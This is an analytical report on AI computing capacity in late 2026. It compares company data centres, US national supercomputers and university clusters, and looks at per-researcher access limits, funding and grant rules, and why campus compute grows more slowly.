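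The sites have continued to expand. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks them by the electrical power available to their computers. In November 2026, New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had the most, at about 1,037 megawatts. The second Colossus site had 946, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, and Frontier needs about 40. Epoch AI expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the three sites is uncertain.

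### Why national capacity rises in steps

The US Department of Energy buys a few very large machines, several years apart. Each one raises the national record sharply, and the record then stays nearly flat until the next one arrives:

| Fastest US national machine | Entered the TOP500 | 16-bit peak (FLOP/s) | Compared with previous | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 2018 | 3.5 × 10^18 | – | $200 million |
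| Frontier | 2022 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 4.2× | $600 million |
| El Capitan | 2024 | 4.4 × 10^19 | 3.0× | $600 million |

The record did not grow from 2019 to 2021, then grew by more than 300 percent in the following year. It did not grow again until late 2024, when El Capitan tripled it.

Companies took the lead only recently. In June 2023, Frontier was still the fastest AI machine that Pilz and colleagues had recorded. By June 2024, Meta had passed it with a cluster of about 25,000 H100s. El Capitan, which joined the TOP500 that November, was nearly twice as fast as Meta's cluster and would have retaken the lead six months earlier. But by November Colossus was running with 100,000 chips, and three months later it had 200,000.

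Slow purchasing makes it hard for a laboratory to respond to such changes. The department signed the contract for El Capitan in 2019, before GPT-3 existed, and the machine entered the TOP500 five years later. xAI doubled Colossus in about five months. The laboratories also have to pay for 64-bit speed, while a company building for AI can spend its whole budget on lower-precision speed.

The US has three exascale machines, which exceed 10^18 FLOP/s at 64 bits: El Capitan, Frontier and Argonne National Laboratory's Aurora. Their combined LINPACK score in November 2026 was 4.17 exaFLOP/s, about a fifth of the total for the TOP500 list.

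They also hold the top three places on the mixed-precision test HPL-MxP. El Capitan still leads with its score from June 2025, followed by Aurora with 11.6 exaFLOP/s and Frontier with 11.4, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). The largest company sites don't appear in that ranking either.

### The Department of Energy's new AI machines

The department has recently begun to acquire machines specifically for AI, and has changed how it acquires them. In October 2025 it announced a $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD for two machines at Oak Ridge. The first, Lux, uses AMD's MI355X chips and entered the TOP500 in 14th place in November 2026 (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). Lux went from announcement to ranking in about a year, compared with five years for El Capitan. The second, Discovery, is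 larger and is planned for delivery in 2028.

Also in October 2025, the department announced two machines to be built at Argonne with Nvidia and Oracle. Equinox is to have 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and Solstice 100,000. A Blackwell chip is a little more than twice as fast as an H100 at 8-bit precision, so Solstice would provide over 200,000 H100-equivalents, about five times El Capitan's total. Solstice would be the largest increase yet in national AI capacity, but it would have only about 30 percent of the compute that Meta's Prometheus had in May 2026.

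These machines are meant to support the Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' computers and scientific data in a single platform. Researchers are to use it to train models for science and to run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of experiments. An executive order cannot provide money, so how much the programme adds to national compute depends on how much Congress funds and the companies contribute.

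Department officials said that under the AMD partnership, the companies would provide the capital and the machines, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing time. This lets a laboratory get new chips sooner than its own budget would allow, but researchers may be able to use only part of a machine that the public thinks of as national.

Such machines also make growth harder to measure. Pilz and colleagues exclude systems with joint public and private ownership from both growth rates. If partnerships become the normal way to build national machines, a public trend calculated this way could show slow growth while the laboratories' capacity was rising quickly. Counting the partnerships in full would overstate public growth, because some of the computing time goes to the companies.

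### The November 2026 TOP500

Only 27 machines (5.4 percent) were new to the November 2026 TOP500, the fewest in the list's history. At that rate, it would take more than nine years to replace all 500. The top ten machines and their order had not changed since June. The United States had 163 machines on the list, more than any other country, and China had 18, according to Xinhua.

The total performance of the list rose 4.4 percent in the five months to November, to 19.57 exaFLOP/s. The minimum speed needed to make the list rose slightly faster over the same period, by 7.3 percent, to 2.86 petaFLOP/s. Since June 2025, total performance has grown by 41 percent, or 28 percent a year. China's LineShine accounts for 2.2 of the 5.7 exaFLOP/s added since then, and without it the total would have grown about 17 percent a year.

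Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, attributes the low turnover to AI data centres taking up the new hardware. Sales figures are consistent with this, since chipmakers are selling far more compute than ever and very little of it appears on the list. High demand could have delayed laboratories' orders or made them too expensive. But a count of new entries does not distinguish unbuilt machines from those whose owners chose not to submit a score. The count is good evidence that traditional supercomputing centres added little in 2026, but weak evidence of why.

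## How much compute do universities have now, and how much can one researcher use?

The largest AI machine at any US university in late 2026 has 4,000 chips, but it is a national machine. The biggest clusters that universities run for their own people have about 250 to 1,150 chips. One researcher can typically use one to sixteen of these chips at a time.

### The largest systems

The table lists eight large systems, based on their operators' announcements. H100-equivalents are calculated from each chip's peak 16-bit speed, so an A100 counts as 0.31, an RTX PRO 6000 as 0.5, an H100 or H200 as 1 and a B200 as 2.3.

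| System | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Date | Cost | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, Texas Advanced Computing Center (**national**) | 4,000 Grace Blackwell | 9,200 | November 2026, early users | – | Researchers nationwide |
| Nexus, Georgia Tech (**national**) | – | – | October 2026 | $20 million | Researchers nationwide, for at least 90% of capacity |
| HiPerGator AI, University of Florida | 504 B200 | 1,160 | October 2025 | $33 million | Faculty who buy a share, and people they sponsor |
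| Center for Generative AI, University of Texas at Austin | Over 1,000 | 1,000 or more | Announced November 2025 | – | The university's faculty and student researchers |
| Kempner cluster, Harvard | 424 H200, 384 H100, 192 RTX PRO 6000, 144 A100 | 950 | Spring 2026 | – | Kempner Institute affiliates first |
| VISION, Texas A&M | 760 H200 | 760 | 2025–26 | $45 million | The Texas A&M University System |
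| Empire AI Beta, New York | 288 B200 | 660 | August 2026 | $40 million | Ten member institutions |
| Redtail, University of Utah | 264 H200 | 264 | July 2026 | $50 million over five years | Utah universities, state bodies and companies |

Horizon has nearly twice as much AI compute as the six campus systems together. Yarbrough (2026), in *Horizon Opens to Early Users*, reports a LINPACK score of 132 petaFLOP/s, which put it 24th in the November TOP500. Its projected peak after its ordinary processors arrive in early 2027 is 180 petaFLOP/s, well below the figure of about 400 petaFLOP/s that Shu and colleagues had listed.

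The host universities have far less compute for their own researchers. The Texas centre now has nearly 5,500 AI chips, but 4,000 of them are in Horizon. UT News (2025) reported that a little over 1,000 chips were reserved for the university's own researchers. Georgia Tech guarantees its own researchers at most a tenth of Nexus (Georgia Tech, 2026).

Some advertised speeds are about twice what the chips can do in ordinary training. *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard* (John, 2026) lists the Kempner cluster at 1.79 exaFLOP/s. None of the cluster's 1,144 chips is faster than an H100 at 16 bits, so its true peak is at most about 1.1 exaFLOP/s, and the weights used here give 0.95 exaFLOP/s. Horizon's advertised 20 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits would be 5 petaFLOP/s per chip, also about double what the chips can do in ordinary training. Both figures are consistent with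 Nvidia's practice of quoting a doubled peak for calculations in which half the numbers are zero, but training runs rarely benefit from that speedup.

Claims to have the most powerful university machine need similar care. Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M supercomputer named most powerful among US universities* (2026) made the claim for VISION in June, based on LINPACK. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026) made the same claim for Beta in August. By then, Florida had installed 504 of the chips Beta uses, and Beta had 288.

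TOP500's *Beta* lists the New York machine at 7.51 petaFLOP/s, while VISION scored 34.82. These scores make Beta look much weaker for AI than it is. The core count in its entry matches a run on only 216 of its 288 chips, and the test uses 64-bit arithmetic, at which Beta's Blackwell chips are slower than VISION's H200s. At 16 bits, each Blackwell chip is more than twice as fast as an H200, and VISION as a whole is ahead by only about 15 percent.

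The costs aren't comparable either. VISION works out at about $59,000 per chip and Redtail at $189,000, although both use the same type of chip. KPCW's *University of Utah’s ‘AI supercomputer’ debuts among fastest systems in the world* (2026) calls Redtail's $50 million a price tag, but the University of Utah describes it as public and private investment over five years, so it probably covers much more than the hardware.

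### How fast individual campuses have grown

A few operators have published enough dated chip counts to calculate growth in AI compute directly:

| Cluster | Period | H100-equivalents | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempner, Harvard | Spring 2023 – spring 2026 | 45 → 950 | 176% |
| Kempner, Harvard | Autumn 2023 – spring 2026 | 430 → 950 | 37% |
| HiPerGator AI, Florida | 2020 or mid-2021 – October 2025 | 350 → 1,160 | 27–32% |
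| Center for Generative AI, Texas | 2024 – November 2025 | 600 → 1,000 or more | At least 29% |
| Empire AI, New York | January 2025 – August 2026 | 104 → 850 | About 280% |

All of these growth rates are above the 18 percent that Shu and colleagues gave for universities. But they probably overstate growth at a typical university, because universities publicize new machines and rarely announce that they haven't bought any. Every period in the table also ends at or soon after a purchase or the announcement of one.

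Harvard's measured growth rate depends heavily on the dates chosen. The Kempner Institute's *Kempner AI Cluster* lists 144 A100s from spring 2023, 384 H100s from that autumn, and no further additions until 2026. By calendar year, the cluster did not grow in 2024 or 2025, then grew 121 percent in 2026, a compound average of 30 percent a year over the three years.

University of Florida's *Supercharging AI Research* dates the completion of the university's previous main AI machine to mid-2021. Its successor arrived at least four years later, in October 2025. The number of main AI chips fell from 1,120 A100s to 504 B200s, but their combined 16-bit speed rose 3.3-fold. If neither Florida nor the Kempner Institute adds to its cluster until some time in 2028, each cluster's average growth will have fallen to 18 percent a year, measured from 2021 for Florida and from autumn 2023 for Kempner.

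The Texas Advanced Computing Center waited even longer for a faster system, from Frontera in 2019 to Horizon in 2026. Its best LINPACK score rose 5.6-fold, an average of 28 percent a year, but all of that growth came with Horizon.

One purchase can also greatly increase computing capacity at a university that starts with little. *University of Utah AI supercomputer aims to boost research* (KSL) reports that the Redtail supercomputer triples the university's computing capacity. An earlier round of AI chips there cost $2.15 million. *University of Utah retains operational sovereignty with Redtail* (Gayton, 2026) reports that unrestricted research is moving to Redtail, which frees space on older machines for work on protected data such as medical records.

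VISION tripled capacity at Texas A&M too, but it first appeared in the TOP500 sixteen months after Texas A&M Stories (2025) announced the purchase in February 2025. When New York's Empire AI announced Beta, it expected to finish its permanent computing centre in 2026, but by August 2026 the University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Beta now fully online* (2026) gave the expected completion date as the end of 2027.

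Operators often claim more growth than their chip counts support. In January 2025 the University of Florida (2025) expected the new HiPerGator to be seven to ten times as fast as the old one, and in October it said 30 times (University of Florida, 2025). Comparing the new chips at 8-bit precision with the old ones at 16-bit gives 6.7 times, so the January estimate is roughly right if researchers switch to the lower precision. A 30-fold speedup would require even lower precision or a different kind of work, such as running trained models.

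New York's figures differ in the same way. The consortium advertises an 11-fold gain in training capacity for Beta over its first system, Alpha, while the University at Albany's *Empire AI Beta*, written for the university's researchers, puts the gain at up to sevenfold. Harrison's *Alpha hardware* lists 13 servers in Alpha with eight H100s each, which makes Beta about 6.3 times as fast as Alpha at 16 bits.

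### From the machine to the person

Researchers on a shared cluster submit jobs to a queue, and a program called a scheduler determines which job starts next and on which chips. The operator sets limits so that a few people can't occupy the whole cluster.

*Cluster Usage Policies*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, limits each user to 16 chips at once and each account, which typically covers one laboratory, to 96. All undergraduates share one account with a limit of 4 chips. A single job may run for up to two days. Sixteen chips are 1.4 percent of the cluster, so 71 users at their limits would use nearly all of it.

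Users can exceed these standard limits in two ways. They can submit extra work to a separate queue with no cap, but more urgent jobs may interrupt it, so they have to save their progress regularly. They can also ask for a reservation. John reports that one project could reserve nearly 400 H200s while everyone else continued on the remaining chips. A Kempner researcher therefore has routine access to 16 chips and occasional access to about 25 times as many.

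Few universities could do the same. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs the institute, called demand for AI chips at Harvard "essentially infinite" in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). Harvard is considering a second cluster, about the size of the institute's, for the whole university to use. Sabatini expects it to double the university's AI capacity, which implies that the institute holds most of Harvard's current capacity.

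Empire AI first has to divide its machines among its member institutions. *The Empire AI Alpha Fairshare and Performance Model* (Arias) describes 192 chips in regular service for ten members as of March 2026, with a limit of 96 chips per member. An equal split would give each member about 19. The Beta system adds 288 faster chips, but more than 300 projects were waiting for it when it opened, so there would be less than one chip per project if they all ran at once.

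Other universities ration total use or charge for it. Michigan State University's *GPU and CPU Usage Limitation Imposed on General Accounts* caps users who haven't paid for a share at 10,000 chip-hours, enough to run one chip for nearly 14 months or eight for 52 days. These users previously had no limit, and they can apply for more hours. Florida requires faculty to invest in HiPerGator before they or their students can use it. The cluster has nearly 7,000 users, about 14 for every B200, although many don't need one. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that access to Utah's Redtail depends on a call for proposals.

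Within these limits, many schedulers use a rule called fair share, which gives a person's next job lower priority the more computing they have done recently. On the cluster at Finland's Aalto University, the weight given to past use halves every 14 days. Aalto Scientific Computing's *The dilemma of setting Slurm parameters* explains that one user can still occupy most of the chips if nobody else was waiting when their jobs started. Later arrivals then have to wait for those jobs to finish.

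How long people wait depends mainly on how busy the machine is. According to NVIDIA, VISION runs at 95 to 98 percent utilization across seven institutions, so on average only 15 to 38 of its 760 chips are idle. A job that needs eight chips might start quickly, but one that needs 64 almost always has to wait. Texas A&M University's user documentation, *TAMUS Vision*, lists 720 chips, so researchers may have access to slightly fewer than the university bought.

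### What academics report

The most quoted figure for academic access comes from a small survey in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). In April 2024, 50 academic AI researchers from 35 institutions in several countries reported how many chips they could use for one experiment, and for how long. About 60 percent of them were PhD students. The typical respondent could use four chips for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days.

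Most of those chips were A100s or cheaper models, and only 10 percent of respondents had access to any H100s. Four A100s equal about 1.2 H100s. A Kempner user's standard limit today is 16 chips, so if all of them are H100s or H200s, the limit is about 13 times what the typical respondent had.

Forty-one percent of respondents said their institution's cluster couldn't run one job across several servers, which usually limits a job to eight chips. One respondent reported waits of up to two or three days, and another said waits were much longer before conference deadlines. Eighty-five percent had no budget to rent cloud computers. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their cluster 3 out of 5 or lower.

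These results are rough. The team recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels, and people short of chips may have been more eager to answer. The survey also predates the current form of every system in the table above. But *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on it in November 2026, which suggests that nothing better has replaced it.

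An earlier survey of 229 language-technology researchers, some of them at companies, found even greater inequality (*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, 2023). Sixty-two percent reported having access to fewer than eight chips. Fifteen people, each with more than 100, had 86 percent of the total, an average of about 640 each. The 88 percent with the fewest chips averaged about five. Researchers at large companies had more chips than academics, so the survey doesn't show how much of this inequality was among universities.

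A limit of eight or sixteen chips may be enough for a lot of research. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, concluded that few researchers would need hundreds of chips for weeks, while many would need four to eight for interactive use. But people plan their research around the machines they have. Khandelwal and colleagues found that most of their respondents would run experiments that needed more compute if they had the hardware.

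### Rich and poor institutions

A professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s. Together, these gaming chips have about 28% of the speed of one H100 at 16 bits. Harvard's Kempner cluster was about 1,500 times as fast at the time. The gap between individual researchers is smaller because fewer people share a small college's hardware, but a single Kempner user's 16 chips would still be 57 times as fast as everything the college had.

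Most institutions probably fall between these two. Bowdoin College's *HPC Cluster Queues, Policies, and Hardware Overview* lists about 20 chips for the whole college. The University of Virginia, a large research university, won a federal grant in 2026 for 36 Grace Hopper chips, each roughly equal to an H100. UVA Research News' *36 Grace Hopper Superchips Coming to UVA to Support Brain Data Research* (2026) describes them as one of the country's most powerful university resources for neuroscience.

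There is no census of chips by campus, but research spending gives some idea of how much compute varies between universities. Allen and Taufer compared computing research expenditure at 146 universities in the top US category for research activity. The median was $6.1 million in states that qualify for an NSF programme for places with little federal research money, and $14.9 million in other states.

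The differences also seem to be growing. In an annual survey of computing departments that award PhDs, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the most recent year, but barely changed at the 10th and 25th percentiles. These sums include salaries and much else, so they don't measure compute, but departments with flat budgets are unlikely to be buying large clusters. The survey leaves out colleges that award no PhDs, which are probably the worst equipped.

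National machines don't fully correct this imbalance. Researchers at the top category of universities used about three quarters of the computing time on NSF's shared systems between 2014 and 2023, according to Allen and Taufer. Some of that reflects where most researchers work, since the same universities had 71 percent of the users.

International data are even scarcer. Khandelwal and colleagues quote a respondent in Oman who found it hard to get AI chips anywhere in the Middle East, and one in Switzerland who expected all Swiss universities to share 10,000 H100s. That would give Switzerland, with about nine million people, slightly more AI compute for its universities than Horizon offers to the whole United States. These two anecdotes show that a national machine can matter more than anything a campus owns, but they can't establish how much countries differ.

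*An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (Roth and Posner, 2026) checked the websites of 102 German institutions that teach computer science. It found that 61.8 percent ran their own high-performance cluster, but only 23.0 percent documented that it was available for teaching. Students may therefore have no access even where a cluster exists. The count includes clusters of every kind, many of which may have few or no AI chips.

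### Do companies have 1,000 times more compute?

Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI*, a policy brief from Stanford, write that companies have over 1,000 times more compute than universities. People sometimes date the claim to 2025, but the brief came out in December 2024. It gives no calculation, though it does include chip purchases for three companies and three universities. Dividing one by the other gives:

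| Company chips ÷ university chips | Texas (600) | Harvard (384) | Princeton (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, planned for end of 2024 (1.8 million) | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,000 |
| Meta, announced purchase (350,000) | 580 | 910 | 1,170 |
| xAI, one cluster (100,000) | 170 | 260 | 330 |

Only four of the nine ratios are above 1,000, and three of those depend on Microsoft's planned number of chips, which looks too high. Epoch AI's estimates imply that all AI chips sold by the end of 2024 came to about 6.7 million H100-equivalents, so Microsoft would have owned 27 percent of them. A year later, the largest owner, Google, had about a quarter of the total. For 2024, then, the claim holds for the very largest companies compared with a well-equipped university, but not for a company like xAI.

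It has become more accurate since. A quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 was about 5 million H100-equivalents, or 4,300 times as much as HiPerGator AI has. OpenAI was using about 1,500 times as much as HiPerGator AI has, and the largest single site in May 2026, Meta's Prometheus, had about 660 times as much. For a university with 36 chips, these ratios would be about 32 times as large.

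The ratio between the two sectors as a whole is probably smaller, because there are many more universities than big technology companies. The five companies with the most compute had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the six campus systems in the first table have about 4,800. If all US universities together had ten times as much as those six, which is only a guess, the five companies would have about 300 times as much as the universities.

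## Why do university clusters grow more slowly?

Companies have added compute quickly mainly because they spend more on it every year. Few universities can do that, but AI chips keep improving, so even an unchanged budget buys more compute each year. A simple model estimates the growth from better chips alone.

### Growth on a constant budget

Suppose a university spends the same sum on AI chips every year, adjusted for inflation, and retires each purchase after five years. Its stock is then the sum of its last five purchases. If performance per dollar rises by a fixed percentage each year, every purchase is that much larger than the one before, and the whole stock grows at the same rate. A changing budget adds a second factor:

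stock growth = (1 + budget growth) × (1 + growth in performance per dollar) − 1

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by about 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. It calculated this by dividing the combined performance of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. The measure weights each operation by its number of bits, so a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't count as progress.

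If the university's first purchase provides 100 units of compute, its later purchases and its stock look like this:

| Year | Newest purchase | Stock (last five purchases) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 493 | 1,295 |
| 6 | 734 | 1,929 |
| 7 | 1,094 | 2,874 |

The newest purchase always makes up 38 percent of the stock and the oldest only 8 percent. Keeping machines for seven years instead of five would therefore increase the stock by only about 9 percent, and the stock would still grow by 49 percent a year. How long a university keeps its machines affects how much compute it has but not how fast that compute grows. The same is true of anything else that reduces capacity by a constant proportion.

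Growing faster than 49 percent takes a rising budget:

| Yearly change in budget | Yearly growth of stock |
|---|---|
| −21% | 18% |
| 0% | 49% |
| +10% | 64% |
| +68% | 150% |

The last row describes the market as a whole, where the compute sold each quarter is still growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 gives 1.68, so buyers' spending must be rising by about 68 percent a year. To keep pace, a university that now spends $5 million a year would have to spend $67 million a year five years from now.

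The 49 percent is an average across all buyers, and the gains were uneven over time. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. A university that bought H100s in early 2023 and the same generation again in late 2025 gained only about 8 percent a year, compared with about 47 percent for one that moved to the newest Blackwell chips.

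That choice can matter more than the size of the budget. Texas A&M paid about $59,000 per H100-equivalent, while Florida, which bought Blackwell chips, paid about $28,000. The two prices may not cover the same things.

### What would growth of 18 percent imply?

If performance per dollar followed Epoch AI's trend, the survey's university growth rate of 17.8 percent would imply that budgets fell by 21 percent a year, or 69 percent over five years. Older estimates put the improvement in performance per dollar at about 30 percent a year, which would imply that budgets fell by 9 percent a year, or 39 percent over five years.

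Florida, one of the few campuses with enough data to check, doesn't fit that picture. At Epoch AI's prices, a Grace Blackwell chip provides about 2.7 times the performance per dollar of an A100. The AI chips in Florida's newer machine have 3.3 times the combined speed of those in its older one, so Florida probably spent about a fifth more on chips. This is a rough estimate, because Epoch AI's A100 prices start in 2023 and Florida bought a different version of the Blackwell chip. But it suggests that a constant budget would have bought close to Florida's growth of 27 to 32 percent a year.

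Older machines could explain the 18 percent growth rate without any fall in budgets, if they make up most of university capacity. Suppose AI chips supplied a fifth of that capacity in 2020 and the amount they supplied grew by 49 percent a year, while the other four fifths didn't grow. The total would then have risen 2.27-fold in five years, or 17.8 percent a year.

Some evidence supports this explanation. Shu and colleagues estimate that universities typically have six ordinary processors (CPUs) for every GPU, while Frontier has four GPUs for every CPU. The LINPACK scores they rely on also miss most of the progress in AI chips, as in Florida, where the score rose by 2 percent. They don't publish their inputs, so this can't be settled, but a measure dominated by CPUs and 64-bit arithmetic is a more likely explanation than a 69 percent cut in spending.

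### Machines that earn no money

A company can use the revenue from one machine to justify buying the next, but a university cluster brings in very little, even where researchers pay to use it. Shu and colleagues report that the University of Florida charged its researchers $1,200 for a five-year share of one GPU. If researchers had bought shares in all 1,120 of the old machine's A100s, the university would have collected $1.34 million, about 4 percent of the cost of the replacement.

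Florida keeps the price low on purpose and pays for power, cooling and staff centrally. This makes sense if the aim is more research, but heavy use then doesn't bring in the money for a larger machine. The university does benefit in other ways, such as publications, grants and easier recruitment, but these are hard to turn into a hardware budget.

Some centres have outside income. The University of Southern California sells yearly subscriptions to its servers, and the Texas Advanced Computing Center has a programme for industrial partners. Shu and colleagues do not say how much either brings in.

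In the model, a lack of revenue slows growth by keeping the budget flat. Even if each machine earned enough to buy a replacement at the same price, the university's compute would grow at only 49 percent. To match the market, each machine would have to earn enough to buy a much more expensive one.

### Refresh cycles

Shu and colleagues attribute the slow growth of university clusters to limited capital and to refresh cycles of three to five years. As stated, the refresh cycles don't explain the slow growth, because the study covered five years and a university on such a cycle would have replaced its machine at least once in that time.

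Suppose a university saves its budget and buys one large machine every five years. Its compute then jumps 7.3-fold with each purchase, an average of 49 percent a year. The combined compute of many universities that bought in different years would grow at close to that rate.

Refresh cycles matter more if they are longer than assumed in the survey. The Texas Advanced Computing Center went seven years between Frontera and a faster machine, so a five-year window could easily miss the replacement. Growth also slows for a time when tight budgets lead universities to postpone replacements, but that slowdown comes from the postponement rather than the normal refresh cycle.

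### Equipment grants

US universities can apply for federal grants for clusters, but these are small. NSF's Major Research Instrumentation programme pays for shared scientific equipment of all kinds, so proposals for AI chips compete with those for laboratory instruments. NSF's *Summary Tables* put the programme at $31 million in fiscal year 2024, less than the price of Florida's machine. For fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, the administration requested $20 million.

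The programme also stopped taking new proposals for more than two years. NSF (2025) announced that it would return without review any proposals submitted in October and November 2025, and would spend available money on those left over from the previous round, which closed in November 2024. The next round opens in January 2027.

The new rules cap a grant at $4 million, according to Stanford's *NSF Major Research Instrumentation Program*. At Florida's price per chip, that would buy about 61 B200s, or 140 H100-equivalents. Universities may not add their own money to a project, so the cap applies to the whole cost. The rules also no longer list consortia among eligible applicants, which makes it harder for several universities to apply for a machine together. But a university may now submit as many proposals as it likes.

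Federal money for research computing goes mainly to national facilities. NSF's *Major Research Equipment and Facilities Construction Account* lists a fiscal year 2026 request of $201 million for the project that includes Horizon, ten times the request for the whole equipment programme. This is a reasonable way to serve researchers at many universities, but it increases national compute without expanding campus clusters.

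Small grants keep university compute low, but they slow its growth only if they shrink or fail to keep up with the cost of useful machines. No single grant from the programme could have paid for any of the large campus systems with a published price, so the grants probably matter most to universities that would otherwise have a few dozen chips or none.

### Science budgets in 2025 and 2026

Research grants also fund clusters, because groups often spend part of them on servers. NSF's overall budget has fallen only slightly. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* reports that Congress held it at $9.1 billion in fiscal year 2025 and that the administration requested a 57 percent cut for the following year. Congress rejected most of that cut and provided $8.75 billion.

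Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, reports that NSF's main research account received exactly the same amount in fiscal years 2024 and 2026, but much less of it went to ordinary research. The six traditional research directorates, one of which covers computing, lost 16 percent of their combined funding, while a newer directorate for technology and partnerships gained 46 percent. Widder has spent a career advocating for NSF, but the comparison uses the agency's own spending plan.

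The number of grants has fallen faster still. NSF made 8,377 awards in fiscal year 2025, 21 percent fewer than the year before, according to the American Institute for Medical and Biological Engineering (AIMBE, 2026). Widder reports that by late June 2026, NSF had made about half as many awards as it had by the same point in 2025. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that NSF had withheld about a fifth of its main research budget over the past year.

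The next federal budget is still undecided. The president's request would cut NSF by 54.7 percent and the Department of Energy's Office of Science by 15 percent, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, reports that the House backed a 20 percent cut to NSF, that the Senate's draft would give it a modest increase, and that the deadline is 11 December.

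These cuts came too late to explain most of the slow growth since 2020, but they could greatly reduce university compute from now on. In the model, if the university skips its purchase in year 6, its compute falls by 8 percent instead of rising by 49 percent. Even if it returns to its normal budget in year 7, it still has a quarter less compute than it would have had.

The market shows an early sign of this. In *Five Big Questions for HPC-AI in 2025*, Snell (2025), of the market research firm Intersect360, estimated that spending on high-performance computing and AI outside the large internet companies would fall by 4.5 percent that year, and attributed the fall to cuts in US academic grants and at some federal agencies. Server spending was flat, so most of the fall was in other parts of the market. The estimate covers companies and governments as well as universities.

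### Grant rules for hardware and cloud

Universities add a percentage, called overhead, to most federal grant spending to pay for buildings, power and administration. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Modified Total Direct Cost (MTDC)* applies overhead to services, such as renting a chip from a cloud company, but not to equipment purchases, such as buying a server.

In University of Washington's *UW waives indirect cost on cloud services*, a $100,000 cluster costs a grant $100,000, while $100,000 of cloud time costs it $157,000. Yet the cluster costs the university far more than the cloud time does, because it needs space, electricity, cooling and repairs. Grochow, an adviser to the university network Internet2, pointed out in 2015 that researchers don't pay these costs when they buy their own machines.

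The rule therefore can't explain why universities own so little hardware, since it encourages them to buy more. It does encourage many small purchases, and it lets researchers choose hardware without considering the power bill, which the university pays from other money. But Northern Arizona University's *Specific updates to Uniform Guidance* notes that equipment must now cost at least $10,000 to be exempt from overhead, up from $5,000, so a cheap workstation may no longer qualify.

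Many universities have relaxed the rule themselves. Washington waived overhead on cloud services, and *What is the F&A rate* explains that the University of Illinois charges none on its campus cluster or contracted cloud time. UW-Madison reduces its overhead rate to 26 percent for researchers who use a university cloud account, which saves them $2,950 on every $10,000 they spend.

It isn't clear how much these changes matter. A 2015 document from COGR, an association of research universities, notes that few university researchers had adopted cloud computing and that the reason was hard to identify. Overhead was one possible reason, but researchers might also have needed more specialized machines.

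Grant overhead helps pay for machine rooms, so a plan to cap it at 15 percent was a bigger threat to campus clusters. At Washington's rate, the cap would have cut the overhead on $1 million of eligible grant spending from $570,000 to $150,000. SRAI's *Hot Issues in Federal Grants Management* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld an order blocking the cap at the National Institutes of Health, and that three other agencies withdrew their appeals. The existing rates therefore remain in force.

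A rewrite of the federal grant rules proposed in May 2026 would also leave the rates unchanged. But according to Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2026), it would give agencies broad power to end grants early in the "national interest". A research group would then take more risk by committing to a machine for five years.

### Prices and small buyers

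Universities generally pay more for compute than the largest companies do. Among the chips Epoch AI tracks, Google's TPU v6e had the best performance per dollar at the end of 2025, about 2.5 times that of Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI bases this on what the chip costs Google, which has it made for its own data centres. Universities can't get that price, though they can rent TPUs from Google at a rate that includes its margin.

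Chips are also only part of the cost of a cluster. Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of an H100 at $26,000, less than half of what Texas A&M paid per chip for its whole system. A rise in the price of server memory or network equipment would make a cluster more expensive but would not affect Epoch AI's trend. If those other costs fall more slowly than chip prices, the compute of a university with a constant budget will grow by less than 49 percent a year.

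Small buyers may also wait longer for delivery. Snell estimates that the largest internet companies account for nearly three quarters of the world's data centre spending, and says suppliers give their orders priority. The slides don't include delivery times for universities, so the size of this effect is unknown. Texas A&M's machine first appeared in the TOP500 sixteen months after the announcement, but preparing the building or running the benchmark could have taken some of that time.

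Delays in getting new machines slow the growth of a university's compute only while the delays are getting longer. Chips improve by 49 percent a year, so the same money buys 70 percent more compute after sixteen months. If every machine arrives sixteen months late, the university's compute is always lower by the same proportion, but it still grows at the normal rate.

### Power, cooling and staff

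A fixed electricity supply limits growth much as a fixed budget does. Once a machine room is using all the power it can get, its compute can grow only as fast as performance per watt. The survey by Shu and colleagues lists a University of Florida machine from 2021 at 30 gigaFLOP/s per watt and New York University's Torch, built a few years later, at 51. That is an improvement of about 14 percent a year at 64-bit precision. Two machines are weak evidence, and efficiency at low precision has probably improved faster, but a full machine room could keep a campus's compute growth well below 49 percent.

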